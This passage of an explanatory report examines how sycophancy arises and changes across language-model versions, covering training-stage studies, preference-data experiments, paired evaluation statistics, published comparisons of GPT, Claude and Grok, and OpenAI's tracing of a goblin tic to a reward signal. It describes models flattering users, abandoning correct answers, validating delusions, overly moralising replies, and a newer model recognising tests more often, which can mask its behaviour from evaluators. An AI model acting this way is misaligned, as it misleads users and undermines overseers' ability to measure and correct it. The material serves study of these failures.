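Yao and colleagues tested four of the same families and found instead that the base models often changed their answers more readily than the finished assistants when the user's suggestion came before the question. They explain this by separating the lead, which is the log-odds of the model's own answer over the suggested one, from the push, which is how much the suggestion reduces the lead. A push of 2 overturns a lead of 1 but not a lead of 5. Post-training made the typical lead two to twenty times larger, so the assistants changed fewer answers even when the push was just as large.

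A developer that counts only changed answers could therefore mistake greater confidence for less sycophancy. This does not fully explain why the two papers differ, because they also disagree about the number of changed answers. Gupta and colleagues gave base models the same prompts as the assistants, but Yao and colleagues also tried this and found that it neither created nor removed the effect. The papers may disagree because Gupta and colleagues combined seven kinds of cues.

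Much of the apparent deference in base models comes from seeing the option's letter in the prompt. When Yao and colleagues included a sentence that mentioned an option without endorsing it, the sentence had between half and all of the effect of a professor's claim that the option was correct.

### Scores after each stage

The two tests in the table come from Yang and colleagues. One measures how often a model gives up a correct answer when the user objects, and the other measures how often it agrees with the user's opinion, where 50% is neutral.

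| Test | Model | Base | After fine-tuning | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giving up correct answers | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Giving up correct answers | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Sharing the user's opinion | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Sharing the user's opinion | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |

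In both models, fine-tuning reduced one kind of sycophancy and increased the other. Preference training then moved the two models in opposite directions on the first test. Saying that either stage "causes sycophancy" would therefore be wrong for at least one row.

The main result from Yang and colleagues is that fine-tuned models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score they reached after preference training. This comparison can understate the effect of preference training, because a model with no preference would still score 50% on the opinion test. Tülu 3 scored 34.8 points above that baseline after fine-tuning and 42.0 points above it after preference training, so fine-tuning accounts for 83% of the excess and preference training for a smaller but not negligible 17%.

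Preference training had a much larger effect in another test of the same OLMo 3 model. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, asked 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study answered correctly, then objected in 11 different ways. OLMo 3 gave up 12% of its answers after fine-tuning and 32% after preference training. In Yang and colleagues' test, the rate rose only from 60.5% to 63.8%. Their test used mathematical and medical questions and increasingly forceful rebuttals, which the fine-tuned model already resisted poorly, so it left less room than the gentler test to detect what preference training added.

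### Retraining the preference stage

Blank and colleagues then retrained the model with different parts of its preference data, which few other studies of sycophancy have done. OLMo 3's developers had used direct preference optimisation on about 260,000 pairs of answers. In roughly half of these pairs, a large Qwen3 model wrote the preferred answer and a very small one wrote the rejected answer. In most of the rest, GPT-4.1 chose between answers from a pool of 23 models.

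Training on the large-versus-small pairs alone raised the rate of abandoned answers from 12% to 35%, slightly above the 32% for the full dataset. The pairs chosen by GPT-4.1 produced less than half the full dataset's increase. These parts of the dataset overlapped or diluted each other, unlike the changes in the invented example, which amplified each other.

The researchers then swapped the labels on the large-versus-small pairs, so that training favoured the small model's answers, and the rate fell to 0.6%. This is the strongest evidence in the study because both versions learned from the same prompts and answers, and only the preference labels differed. When the researchers instead trained on the preferred answers alone, sycophancy rose less than half as much as in the original preference training.

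An AI judge found that 5.9% of preferred answers and 6.4% of rejected ones agreed with the user's view, so the data did not openly reward agreement. But the large model was 22.5 times as likely as the small one to abandon a correct answer under pressure. Across 15 pairs of models used to write the answers, the ratio of the two models' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation in the trained model's rate. The trained model had apparently learned a general difference between the two models that wrote its data from text that showed no examples of that difference.

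The researchers used the model's internal activity to identify the 60,000 pairs most closely associated with the change in behaviour, but removing them left sycophancy about the same. About 75,000 randomly chosen pairs were enough to produce the full effect. A developer that removed one small batch at a time could therefore find no effect from any of them, even though the dataset as a whole was responsible.

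The result also held for Tülu 3, whose preference training had slightly reduced sycophancy on this test. When the researchers replaced its preference data with large-versus-small pairs, sycophancy rose to more than twice its level after fine-tuning. They tested only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and only one kind of sycophancy, so the size of the effect in commercial assistants is unknown.

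These experiments complicate the usual account of a persistent incentive, in which people's approval keeps pushing a model to agree. If a developer used the same pair of teacher models for every version, it would create recurring pressure towards sycophancy even if no user or rater ever preferred agreement. If it adopted that pair in a single update, the same mechanism would look like a regression specific to that update. Retraining the update with the old teachers would reveal the cause, but removing user ratings from its training would not.

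## Comparing two versions on the same test

Anyone who can still use two versions of an assistant can give both the same test, whereas ablations require access to the developer's training process. This method, called version-diff evaluation, shows how much a behaviour changed between the two versions. Developers now publish some of these comparisons in the system cards or model cards that accompany new models.

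### Keeping everything else the same

Different versions of a model can have the same product name. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* compares two versions of ChatGPT's default model, both named GPT-5 Instant, and identifies them by date (15 August and 3 October 2025). Some developers also sell access to dated snapshots, which are fixed copies of a model, through an API (an interface that lets other software use the model).

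Both versions should receive the same prompts under the same settings, including the system prompt, memory, tools and time for reasoning. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports a sycophancy rate of 0.19 when the model reasons before answering and 0.23 when it doesn't. An evaluator who overlooked that setting could mistake the difference for the effect of an update.

The evaluator should also rerun the old version for each comparison, because its published score may be out of date. xAI's 2025 card gives Grok 4 a score of 0.60 on a virology test. In xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), Grok 4 scores 0.55 on that test and Grok 4.20 scores 0.54. The new model therefore seems to be 6 points worse than Grok 4 by the older figure, but only 1 point worse by the newer one. xAI did not explain the discrepancy. It did explain that its earlier refusal results came only from English prompts, although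 the test covered several languages.

Most of these tests use a language model as the grader, and a change in the grader can look like a change in the assistant. Suppose a frozen old version scores 8% for sycophancy in January and 12% in June. The evaluator can regrade the saved January answers with the June grader. If they now score 12% too, the grader has changed. If they still score 8%, the increase came from chance or from a change in how the old version is run.

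Graders should not know which version wrote an answer, and the evaluator should shuffle the two sets together. A grader with the same error rates on both versions will usually understate a difference between them. If it catches 85% of sycophantic answers and wrongly flags 5% of the others, true rates of 8% and 12% will be measured as 11.4% and 14.6%, which shrinks the difference from 4 points to 3.2. Errors that depend on style are worse, because a version that merely sounds warmer may appear more sycophantic.

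Testing through the API isolates the model, while testing the product shows what its users experience. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports some regressions in conversations about suicide and self-harm, which updates to the claude.ai system prompt largely fixed. An API test without that prompt could find regressions that a test of claude.ai would mostly miss. Anthropic was still working on a fix in training, because the claude.ai prompt does not protect people who use the model elsewhere.

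### How much of a difference could be chance?

Suppose an evaluator gives two versions 500 prompts, each containing a user's mistake. The old version endorses the mistake in 40 answers (8%) and the new one in 60 (12%). If the evaluator treats the two sets of answers as independent samples, the 95% margin of error for the difference is

1.96 × √(0.08 × 0.92/500 + 0.12 × 0.88/500) = 3.7 percentage points.

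The difference is therefore 4 points, give or take 3.7, a range that barely excludes zero. But both versions answered the same prompts, so the evaluator can compare their answers prompt by prompt.

| | New version corrects | New version endorses |
|---|---|---|
| Old version corrects | 430 | 30 |
| Old version endorses | 10 | 30 |

The versions behaved alike on 460 prompts. Of the other 40, 30 got worse and 10 got better. These 40 prompts are 8% of the total, which happens to equal the old version's rate of endorsement. The margin for paired answers is

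1.96 × √((0.08 − 0.04²)/500) = 2.5 percentage points.

The difference is still 4 points, but the margin of error is now 2.5 points. If the update had no effect, a prompt whose result changed would be equally likely to get better or worse, and a split at least as uneven as 30 to 10 would occur in about one in 450 tests.

Pairing helps because both versions tend to fail on the same prompts. If their failures had been unrelated, results would have got worse on about 55 prompts and better on 35, and the margin of error would have stayed at 3.7 points.

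Assistants usually answer with some randomness, so the same version may endorse a mistake in one run and correct it in the next. Running the old version twice shows how often this happens without any update. Collecting several answers per prompt reduces this noise, but not the uncertainty from the choice of prompts. If the two sources each contribute half the variance in the example, five answers per prompt narrow the margin from 2.5 points to 1.9, and no number of repeats will bring it below 1.7. Doubling the number of prompts would narrow it to 1.7 with one answer to each.

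The extra prompts must cover different situations, though. Suppose the 500 prompts are 100 situations worded five ways each, and the changes between versions have a correlation of 0.5 within each situation. The margin of error then grows to about 4.3 points, which is larger than the difference between the versions.

A large test can still miss serious harm to a small group, such as the 2% of users who were susceptible in Williams and colleagues' experiments. If an update raised the rate of harmful answers from zero to 50% for 2% of users, the overall rate would rise by 1 percentage point. To measure the harm to that group, an evaluator would need a separate set of prompts written for it.

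The margin matters just as much when a company reports no change. Soon after releasing GPT-5, OpenAI made the model's personality warmer and announced that internal tests showed "no rise in sycophancy" (quoted in *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a thread on OpenAI's forum). The announcement gave neither the number of prompts nor a margin. In the paired example, a measured difference of zero would still be compatible with a rise of about 2 points.

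The same check applies to comparisons by people. Surge AI, a company that sells human evaluations, had 490 paid evaluators compare GPT-4o with GPT-5 in 850 conversations without knowing which was which. They preferred GPT-4o in 48% of cases and GPT-5 in 43%. The 5-point lead has a margin of error of at least 6 points, so the result doesn't show that people preferred either model.

### The apparent decline of GPT-4 in 2023

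In July 2023, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* seemed to confirm many users' suspicion that GPT-4 was getting worse. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) sent the same prompts to the March and June snapshots of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's API, using the default system prompt and keeping randomness low. GPT-4 appeared to have become far worse at one of the tasks, which was to say whether a number was prime.

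In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2023) reported that all 500 numbers in the test were prime. When they tried 500 composite numbers, the March version nearly always guessed "prime", while the June version nearly always guessed "composite". A change in the model's default guess had looked like a collapse in its mathematical ability. The coding test was similarly flawed because it penalised the June version for adding explanatory text around its code, without checking whether the code was correct.

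Chen and colleagues later added 500 composite numbers to their test. GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84.0% to 51.1%, and the June version answered "composite" 98.7% of the time. Narayanan and Kapoor had found both versions equally poor, probably because their test left out composites with any factor below 30. About 19 in 20 composites in the range have such a factor. A model that catches small factors and otherwise guesses "prime" would do well on Chen and colleagues' revised test but badly on Narayanan and Kapoor's.

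Most of the remaining fall came from how GPT-4 responded to an instruction to reason step by step. The March version followed it, in answers that averaged 638 characters, but the June version usually gave only a yes or no. When Chen and colleagues removed the instruction, accuracy was 59.6% in March and 51.0% in June, a gap of 8.6 points, compared with 32.9 points with the instruction.

The comparison had therefore found a real change in behaviour. GPT-4 had stopped following a common instruction, which could easily break software that relied on it. Many readers wrongly took this as proof that the model had lost an ability. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a model's capability, what it can do with a suitable prompt, from its behaviour, what it does with a particular prompt. James Zou, who co-wrote the paper, told Scientific American that it was "very difficult to say" whether either model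 was getting better or worse in general.

### The same mistake in tests of sycophancy

If the user is always wrong in a sycophancy test, a version that contradicts every user will score perfectly, just as a version that always answers "prime" will score perfectly on a test made up of primes. The test should therefore include users who are right, and count how often the assistant wrongly disputes what they say.

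Developers also need to check whether a less sycophantic version has become needlessly harsh. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6, but gave slightly more "wet blanket" responses, which are overly discouraging, dismissive or moralising.

Small details of a prompt can also change test results. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) examined SycEval, a test that measures whether models abandon correct answers. SycEval's results had differed depending on whether the user's objection came before or after the model's answer. Most of that difference came from whether the objection named a particular alternative answer, and little came from the timing. The position of an instruction about the output format also changed how often models gave in. The models gave in at every strength of objection, so their sycophancy was real, but comparisons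 between them could depend on the prompt template.

### GPT-4o and GPT-5

OpenAI compared GPT-5 with the most recent GPT-4o in two ways. The first used the fixed test conversations mentioned earlier, which resembled real use and were likely to provoke bad answers. The main GPT-5 model's sycophancy score was 64% lower (0.052 against 0.145), and the version that reasons before answering scored lower still. The second used early A/B tests with real users. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the system card, quotes OpenAI's preliminary measurements, in which sycophancy was 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

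The fixed messages allow a direct comparison, but OpenAI selected them for difficulty, so the scores don't represent rates in ordinary use. The live test covers ordinary use, but the two models had different conversations because people reply differently when an assistant behaves differently. Since the two methods have different weaknesses but showed similar drops, the improvement is unlikely to come from the choice of messages alone.

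Neither live figure includes a starting level, so a fall of 75% could mean a drop from 4% to 1% of answers, or from 0.4% to 0.1%. If OpenAI's tests defined sycophancy the same way as the score it used as a reward in GPT-5's training, they would measure the improvement where it was largest.

An independent test used a broader definition. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ELEPHANT*, define social sycophancy as excessive protection of the user's self-image, including reluctance to challenge the user. They tested 11 models on four collections of prompts:

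- 3,027 requests for advice.
- 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where readers had agreed that the writer was in the wrong.
- 3,777 statements that contained doubtful assumptions, such as "I think my partner doesn't care about me".
- 1,591 conflicts, each told once by the person readers had supported and once from the wrongdoer's side.

The table lists GPT-4o's scores, then GPT-5's. For the first two collections, each score is the model's rate of the behaviour minus the rate among people. For the doubtful assumptions, it is the model's rate minus 0.5. For the conflicts, it is the share in which the model showed the behaviour towards both sides.

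| Behaviour | Advice | Writer in the wrong | Doubtful assumptions | Both sides of a conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validates the user's feelings or view | 0.56 → 0.44 | 0.76 → 0.45 | Not tested | 0.69 → 0.47 |
| Avoids clear guidance | 0.78 → 0.32 | 0.87 → 0.25 | Not tested | 0.60 → 0.14 |
| Accepts the user's framing | 0.34 → 0.22 | 0.34 → 0.41 | 0.34 → 0.45 | 0.74 → 0.81 |
| Says the user is not at fault | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | 0.40 → 0.22 |

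GPT-5 did better on eight of ELEPHANT's eleven measures, which partly supports OpenAI's result. The three on which it did worse all concern framing. Each score has a margin of error below 0.04, so even the smaller increases, of 0.07, are unlikely to be due to chance.

GPT-5 also remained far from the human baseline. It validated the user in an estimated 66% of its replies to requests for advice, while people did so in 22% of theirs. GPT-5 accepted about 95% of the doubtful assumptions, compared with 84% for GPT-4o.

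These results are an inexact check on OpenAI's because Cheng and colleagues used a GPT-4o snapshot from November 2024, whereas OpenAI used the latest one. They also had GPT-4o grade the answers, including its own. Its labels matched the majority view of three human experts at least 83% of the time, and other models used as graders gave similar scores. The human baseline comes partly from Reddit, where people may be blunter than a good adviser.

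### Better on one definition, worse on another

Suppose a user writes, "My sister is jealous of me. How do I tell her I'm cutting contact?" An old version of an assistant sympathises at length and suggests considering various options. A new version skips the sympathy and drafts a firm message to the sister. The new version is less validating and gives clearer guidance, but neither version asks why the user thinks the sister is jealous. The new version may even make that assumption harder to question, because it directly helps the user act on it.

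A training reward that penalises praise could produce this result, because it doesn't reward the model for examining the user's premise. Ye and colleagues cite research in which sycophantic agreement and sycophantic praise had separable representations inside models, and researchers could change one without the other. A single overall score would not show such a split. On the posts where the writer was in the wrong, the average of the three ELEPHANT scores fell from 0.66 to 0.37, even though acceptance of the user's framing increased.

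The definition of sycophancy also affects comparisons between different models. Gemini, for example, has opposite rankings on SycEval and ELEPHANT. Cheng and colleagues found similar social sycophancy in Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, whereas earlier work had found that the smaller model gave in twice as often on factual questions. Agreement with factual errors is therefore a poor guide to how a model gives personal advice.

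### Comparisons across Claude versions

Anthropic compares versions of Claude with automated audits, in which one model tests another in realistic scenarios. It has published Petri, an open-source tool for running such audits. Anthropic's *Protecting the wellbeing of our users* reports that, in the company's own audits, the Claude 4.5 models scored 70 to 85% lower than Opus 4.1 for sycophancy and encouragement of delusions. Anthropic cautions that the scores show relative performance, not how often the behaviour occurs. *Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, less sycophancy* (2026) explains that Petri's scale runs from 1 to 10 and combines frequency with severity. A lower score could therefore mean that sycophantic answers have become rarer, milder or both.

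The measured difference between two models can depend heavily on the test format. In Anthropic's tests on suicide and self-harm, Opus 4.1 responded appropriately to 97.2% of single messages with clear signs of risk, and Opus 4.5 to 98.6%. In conversations with several turns, they scored 56% and 86%. When Anthropic had them continue real conversations that had begun with older versions, they scored 36% and 91%. The gap was therefore 1.4, 30 or 55 points. A test that uses only single messages could similarly miss most of a regression that develops over a long conversation.

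Tests of later versions gave similarly conflicting results. Opus 4.7's Petri scores for sycophancy were close to those of earlier Claude models, and Anthropic's expert testers reported that it was prone to "sycophantic agreement under pushback". But Anthropic found that Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 when giving relationship advice. Anthropic had prepared training data on such advice for Opus 4.7, which may explain why the improvement was so clear there, although it also found improvements in other areas.

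When a company has several recent models, whether a new one looks better or worse can depend on which earlier model it is compared with. In its audit of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found slightly more misaligned behaviour overall than in Opus 5, but less than in Mythos 5. The overall score also combines changes in opposite directions. Mythos 5.1 accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation more readily than Opus 5, but was less likely than previous models to ignore explicit constraints.

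A newer model may also be better at recognising tests. Sonnet 5 said it might be in a test significantly more often than earlier models did, and researchers could largely distinguish tests from real use by its internal activity. Suppose two versions both endorse mistakes in 4% of conversations they recognise as tests and 12% of all others. If the old version recognises 10% of tests and the new one 60%, their measured rates are 11.2% and 7.2%. The new version appears to have improved by 4 percentage points, but users would notice no difference. Anthropic has so far found only modest effects on behaviour, though it considers the trend worth watching.

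### Three measures of Grok

xAI has published sycophancy figures for three versions of its assistant, Grok. The first measure in the table is how often a user's wrong suggestion changes the model's answer. The second uses pairs of conversations that differ only in the user's opinion, such as whether aliens are real, and counts how often the answers differ substantially. The third is how often the model validates a user's persistent delusions in an audit that xAI built on Petri.

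| Measure | Grok 4 | Grok 4.1 | Grok 4.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers changed by a wrong suggestion | 0.07 | 0.19 with reasoning, 0.23 without | 0.04 |
| Different answers to opposite opinions | 0.36 | Not published | 0.35 |
| Delusions validated | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

On the first measure, the Grok 4.20 card compares the model only with Grok 4, so it shows a modest improvement from 0.07 to 0.04. Readers also need the Grok 4.1 card to see that the score rose in Grok 4.1 and then fell in Grok 4.20.

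On the first and third measures, the behaviour looks like a regression specific to one update, because it worsened in Grok 4.1 and then fell below its earlier level. On the second, it looks more like a steady tendency in Grok 4 and Grok 4.20. Evaluators who chose different tests could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same assistant.

The figures are inconclusive. xAI did not publish margins of error for them or report the second measure for Grok 4.1. It tested Grok 4.1 with the production system prompt but did not state which prompt it used for Grok 4.20's sycophancy tests, so a different prompt could have caused part of the fall. Some of the differences in answers to opposite opinions may also be reasonable responses to what each user wanted to discuss.

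### From a difference to a cause

A sound comparison of two dated versions can show how much behaviour changed on a given test, but not what caused the change if the versions differ in several ways. xAI reported that training Grok 4.1 to be less sycophantic had worked, even though its sycophancy rate was more than twice Grok 4's. The training could still have worked if other changes raised the rate and the training reversed part of the increase. To find out, xAI would have to compare Grok 4.1 with a copy that lacked this training. It would need a similar comparison to test its suggestion that better training against sycophancy explains Grok 4.20's improvement on delusions.

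Finding no difference doesn't rule out a persistent incentive either, because an incentive that affects both versions equally cancels out, as it does in a rollback. A test that is too easy or too hard can also show no difference, because both versions then score near the top or bottom of the scale.

To detect a tendency that two versions share, an evaluator needs a third point of comparison, such as the model before preference-based training or people's answers to the same prompts. On ELEPHANT's requests for advice, GPT-5 validated users 12 points less often than GPT-4o but still 44 points more often than people did. An evaluator who compared only the two models would have missed the 44-point gap. The human baseline reveals that gap, but doesn't show whether it came from a reward, the fine-tuning examples or pretraining.

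## Tracing a behaviour to reward signals, training data and model internals

To find out where a behaviour came from, a developer can examine the scores given to answers during training, the training examples and the activity inside the network. Companies rarely publish such investigations, but OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains how the company traced a mostly harmless habit, mentioning goblins and gremlins in metaphors, through several versions of its models.

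### The goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI first clearly saw the habit in November 2025, after it launched GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so staff checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked them to check those words too. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not publish the underlying rates, and it did not find the rise especially alarming at the time.

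Staff and users noticed a bigger increase with GPT-5.4. This time OpenAI found that the words were concentrated among users who had selected "Nerdy", an optional personality whose system prompt asked for "playful use of language". Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. Nerdy responses therefore mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses did.

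The prompt alone might have caused some of this, since a model told to be playful and nerdy may well mention goblins. To check whether training had also encouraged this, OpenAI had its coding agent, Codex, compare answers the model had written during reinforcement learning. Codex compared those containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that contained neither. The reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score answers with either word higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

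OpenAI had applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet a third of goblin mentions came from elsewhere in ChatGPT. The company therefore tracked the words during training, both with and without the prompt. As mentions rose in answers with the prompt, they rose by nearly the same proportion in answers without it. (The absolute increases could still be very different. For example, mentions would triple in both groups if they rose from 2% to 6% of Nerdy answers and from 0.03% to 0.09% of other answers.) OpenAI concluded that the model had learned the habit in Nerdy training and carried it over to its other answers.

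### How the habit outlived the personality

Developers often reuse a model's answers as examples for further training. OpenAI thinks this created a feedback loop. The Nerdy reward favoured playful answers, some of which mentioned a creature, so the model began mentioning creatures more often. Some of its answers then became examples for supervised fine-tuning, which strengthened the habit. A model can learn a habit from such examples even if no reward currently favours it.

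OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and goblin and gremlin mentions by GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. If former Nerdy users then saw goblins only as often as everyone else, total goblin mentions would have fallen by about two thirds. But GPT-5.5, which OpenAI never launched with the Nerdy personality, showed another increase in mentions over GPT-5.4. Its training had started before the company found the cause. Staff searched its fine-tuning data and found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin". They also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

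OpenAI removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, so OpenAI also told the model in Codex not to mention such creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query", an instruction quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*.

A fault in one reward signal can therefore look like a persistent incentive. Tests of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 would have shown the habit growing from one version to the next, as if all three had been trained under the same incentive. Rolling back from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.4 would probably have reduced the habit, but it could have returned in any later model trained on the same examples.

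Copying alone does not easily explain the growth, though. Suppose that half of each new model's examples come from its predecessor, the other half contain no goblins, and each model reproduces the rate in its data. If goblins appeared in 8 of every 1,000 answers, they would appear in 4 in the next version, then 2, then 1. The rate might have risen because the reused answers came mostly from Nerdy training, where goblins were far more common than in ordinary use. Or GPT-5.5 might itself have trained on the Nerdy reward before OpenAI removed it, which the company neither confirmed nor ruled out. GPT-5.5 could then have learned the habit from that reward as well as inheriting it.

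### Which steps establish a cause?

The concentration of goblin mentions among Nerdy users is a correlation, and people who choose a nerdy personality may also ask more questions about fantasy games. The drop after OpenAI retired Nerdy is closer to an experiment, because OpenAI removed one setting while GPT-5.4 remained in use. The drop is good evidence that the setting produced many of the goblin mentions, but it does not show that the reward had taught the model to make them.

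The reward audit compared answers to the same task, so differences between tasks can't explain the higher scores. But an answer that mentions a goblin may also be more playful throughout, and OpenAI had designed the reward to favour playfulness, so the goblin itself may not have raised the score. A stricter test would change only the creature, turning "a little goblin in your code" into "a little bug in your code", and score the answer again. The 76.2% figure also counts datasets without showing how large the advantage was in each. Small advantages in many datasets could matter less than large ones in a few.

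The comparison with and without the prompt supports OpenAI's conclusion, since the Nerdy reward never scored the answers without the prompt. Another reward signal that slightly favoured whimsy might have scored both kinds of answer and raised mentions everywhere, but this is less likely because the Nerdy reward was the one that stood out in the audit. The fine-tuning data is weaker evidence because it shows that GPT-5.5 could have learned the habit from its examples, but not how much it did.

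Controlled retraining would answer most of these questions. OpenAI could train four copies of a model: one with both the Nerdy reward and the reused creature examples, one with only the reward, one with only the examples, and one with neither. If the copy with only the examples still had the habit, reuse would be enough to pass it on. If the copy with neither still had it, OpenAI would have missed a cause. The repair removed the reward and the examples together, so even if the successor never mentioned goblins, that would not show which of them mattered more. OpenAI's evidence was probably good enough to justify the repair, because both changes were easy to make and unlikely to do harm.

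### A word is easier to trace than flattery

OpenAI could search text for mentions of goblins, though even that took some judgement, as the frog example showed. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) defines a tic as a recurrent expression "only weakly tied to local communicative need", and recommends comparing a model's prose with other writing for similar purposes and audiences.

Sycophancy has no equivalent marker. "You're right" can be sycophantic or helpful, so the investigator usually has to rely on a grader. Suppose 1% of a million fine-tuning examples are sycophantic, and a grader catches 90% of them but also wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It will flag 58,500 examples, of which only 9,000, or about 15%, are sycophantic. Deleting all the flagged examples would mostly remove harmless data.

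The deletion might not work either. Blank and colleagues studied preference data that made models more sycophantic without openly rewarding agreement, so searching it for flattering sentences would not have revealed the cause.

A version of OpenAI's audit for sycophancy would measure separately how much each reward signal favours sycophantic answers. If OpenAI kept the answers from training its April 2025 update, it could still run this audit on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal, but it has not published one.

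### Finding rewards that nobody suspected

OpenAI knew which words to look for when it audited its rewards, but other methods search for unwanted preferences without knowing in advance what they are. *RewardExplainer* (2026) generates possible reasons why a reward model scored one answer above another, then discards those that fail when tested on altered answers. From 50 pairs of answers scored by one public reward model, it identified six suspected flaws, including preferences for redundant elaboration, polished or prestigious language and uncertainty expressed in numbers. Fine-tuning three reward models on data that targeted the flaws improved their results on two tests of bias and largely preserved their general ability. However, a sample of 50 pairs would probably have missed a preference for a word as rare as "goblin".

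Fein and colleagues found that the reward models they tested for sycophancy also give higher rewards to the styles of some language models and lower rewards to those of others. They measured how typical each of 4,800 answers was of each of ten language models, relative to the others. The correlation between this measure and the reward was weak on average (about 0.1 in absolute value), but was between 0.2 and 0.4 for some language models.

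This could give reused outputs an extra advantage. If a reward model favours the style of the developer's previous assistant, it may give higher scores to answers that share that assistant's tics. Fein and colleagues did not follow successive versions of any developer's assistant, so this remains a hypothesis.

A reward model can also inherit a bias from the pretrained network it is built on, as the title of *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) indicates. A developer could then replace all its preference data and still keep the bias if the new reward model started from the same network.

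### What preference datasets reward

Developers can also audit the comparisons from which a reward model learns. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to do this without choosing the features in advance. The method converts the two answers in each pair into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and subtracts one list from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, then represents each difference using about four of 32 possible features. A language model describes each feature from five pairs in which it is strong, and a second model checks the description on new pairs. A regression then estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of being preferred when length is held constant.

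The method separates what a dataset can measure from what its raters prefer. For example, if both answers in every pair agree with the user, the raters cannot express a preference for or against agreement.

Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets and found that the preferences recorded in them often conflict. On LMArena, a website where the public votes between models' answers, refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, and voters often chose toxic content instead. In HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public collection of comparisons, raters penalised answers that complied with violent or illegal requests. Reddit users preferred answers that took a critical stance and emphasised negative consequences, while raters in Community Alignment, the five-country dataset, disliked such answers. An update that changed only the mixture of these datasets could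 therefore create a new incentive.

In the Community Alignment dataset, framing things optimistically and leaving out criticism raised an answer's chance of winning by 12 points. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found only a slight preference for agreement in the same dataset, so this effect is not clear evidence of a taste for sycophancy. Raters can like a cheerful answer without wanting the assistant to endorse everything they believe.

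The method is also poorly suited to finding sycophancy directly. It analyses answers without the user's message, so it can detect agreement with the user only if the answer itself shows it. The researchers also removed questions with objectively correct answers, where it is easiest to recognise that an answer endorses a mistake.

Movva and colleagues acknowledge that most of their results are correlations, but they tested one by changing the data. They took up to 1,000 LMArena pairs that most strongly showed the dislike of refusals, swapped the winning and losing answers, and trained a reward model on the result. It scored 46.2% on a test of safety judgements, compared with 8.9% for a reward model trained on the original labels and 25% for guessing. Its scores on other skills stayed about the same. This is strong evidence that training on those pairs with their original labels made the reward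 model favour unsafe answers, though the researchers did not train an assistant with it.

Deleting the most suspect pairs made little difference in Blank and colleagues' experiment, so sycophancy may be harder to remove this way than LMArena's bias against refusals. That bias was concentrated enough for 1,000 corrections to have a large effect.

### Persona vectors

A persona vector is a pattern in a model's internal activity that corresponds to a character trait. Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that an automated process can build one from a plain description of the trait. The process records the model's activity in answers that show the trait and in answers that don't, averages each group, and subtracts the second average from the first. Adding the vector to the model's activity while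 it writes strengthens the trait, and subtracting the vector weakens it.

A developer can use the vector to monitor training. If a model's answers average 0.2 along the sycophancy vector before an update and 0.5 after it, the update has probably made the model more sycophantic. The developer can also run training examples through the model and inspect those that score highest along the vector. This takes less compute than training a new model without each suspect batch.

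Yang and colleagues used a vector of this kind to look for the source of sycophancy in SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3. They built it from 450 questions in which the user stated an opinion, comparing the model's activity on the option that matched the opinion with its activity on the other option. They then tested the vector's effect on behaviour using 20 new prompts containing misguided beliefs. Adding it raised a sycophancy score out of 100 from 23.0 to 49.5 in SmolLM3 and from 21.5 to 41.8 in Tülu 3. In OLMo 3, adding it barely changed the score (27.2 to 28.0), but subtracting it lowered the score by 11 points.

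Yang and colleagues scored the training data for sycophancy and found that fine-tuning examples and preference examples had similar average scores. But the models were trained on far more fine-tuning examples than preference examples: 43 times as many in SmolLM3, 17 times in OLMo 3 and 7 times in Tülu 3. The four highest-scoring datasets in each family were also fine-tuning datasets. The researchers took this as evidence that most exposure to sycophancy comes from fine-tuning.

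However, exposure is a questionable measure of effect. In preference-based training, a model learns from the difference between the preferred and rejected answers, so a modest number of pairs can have a large influence. The preferred answers scored higher on the vector than the rejected ones in all three families, which suggests preference data was also pushing the models towards sycophancy. The highest-scoring datasets tended to feature named characters and words such as "glad" and "fun", so the vector may partly detect a cheerful tone. The vector also could not be used to assess the last stage of OLMo 3's training, in which agreement with users' opinions rose most, because the developers had released no answers from that stage.

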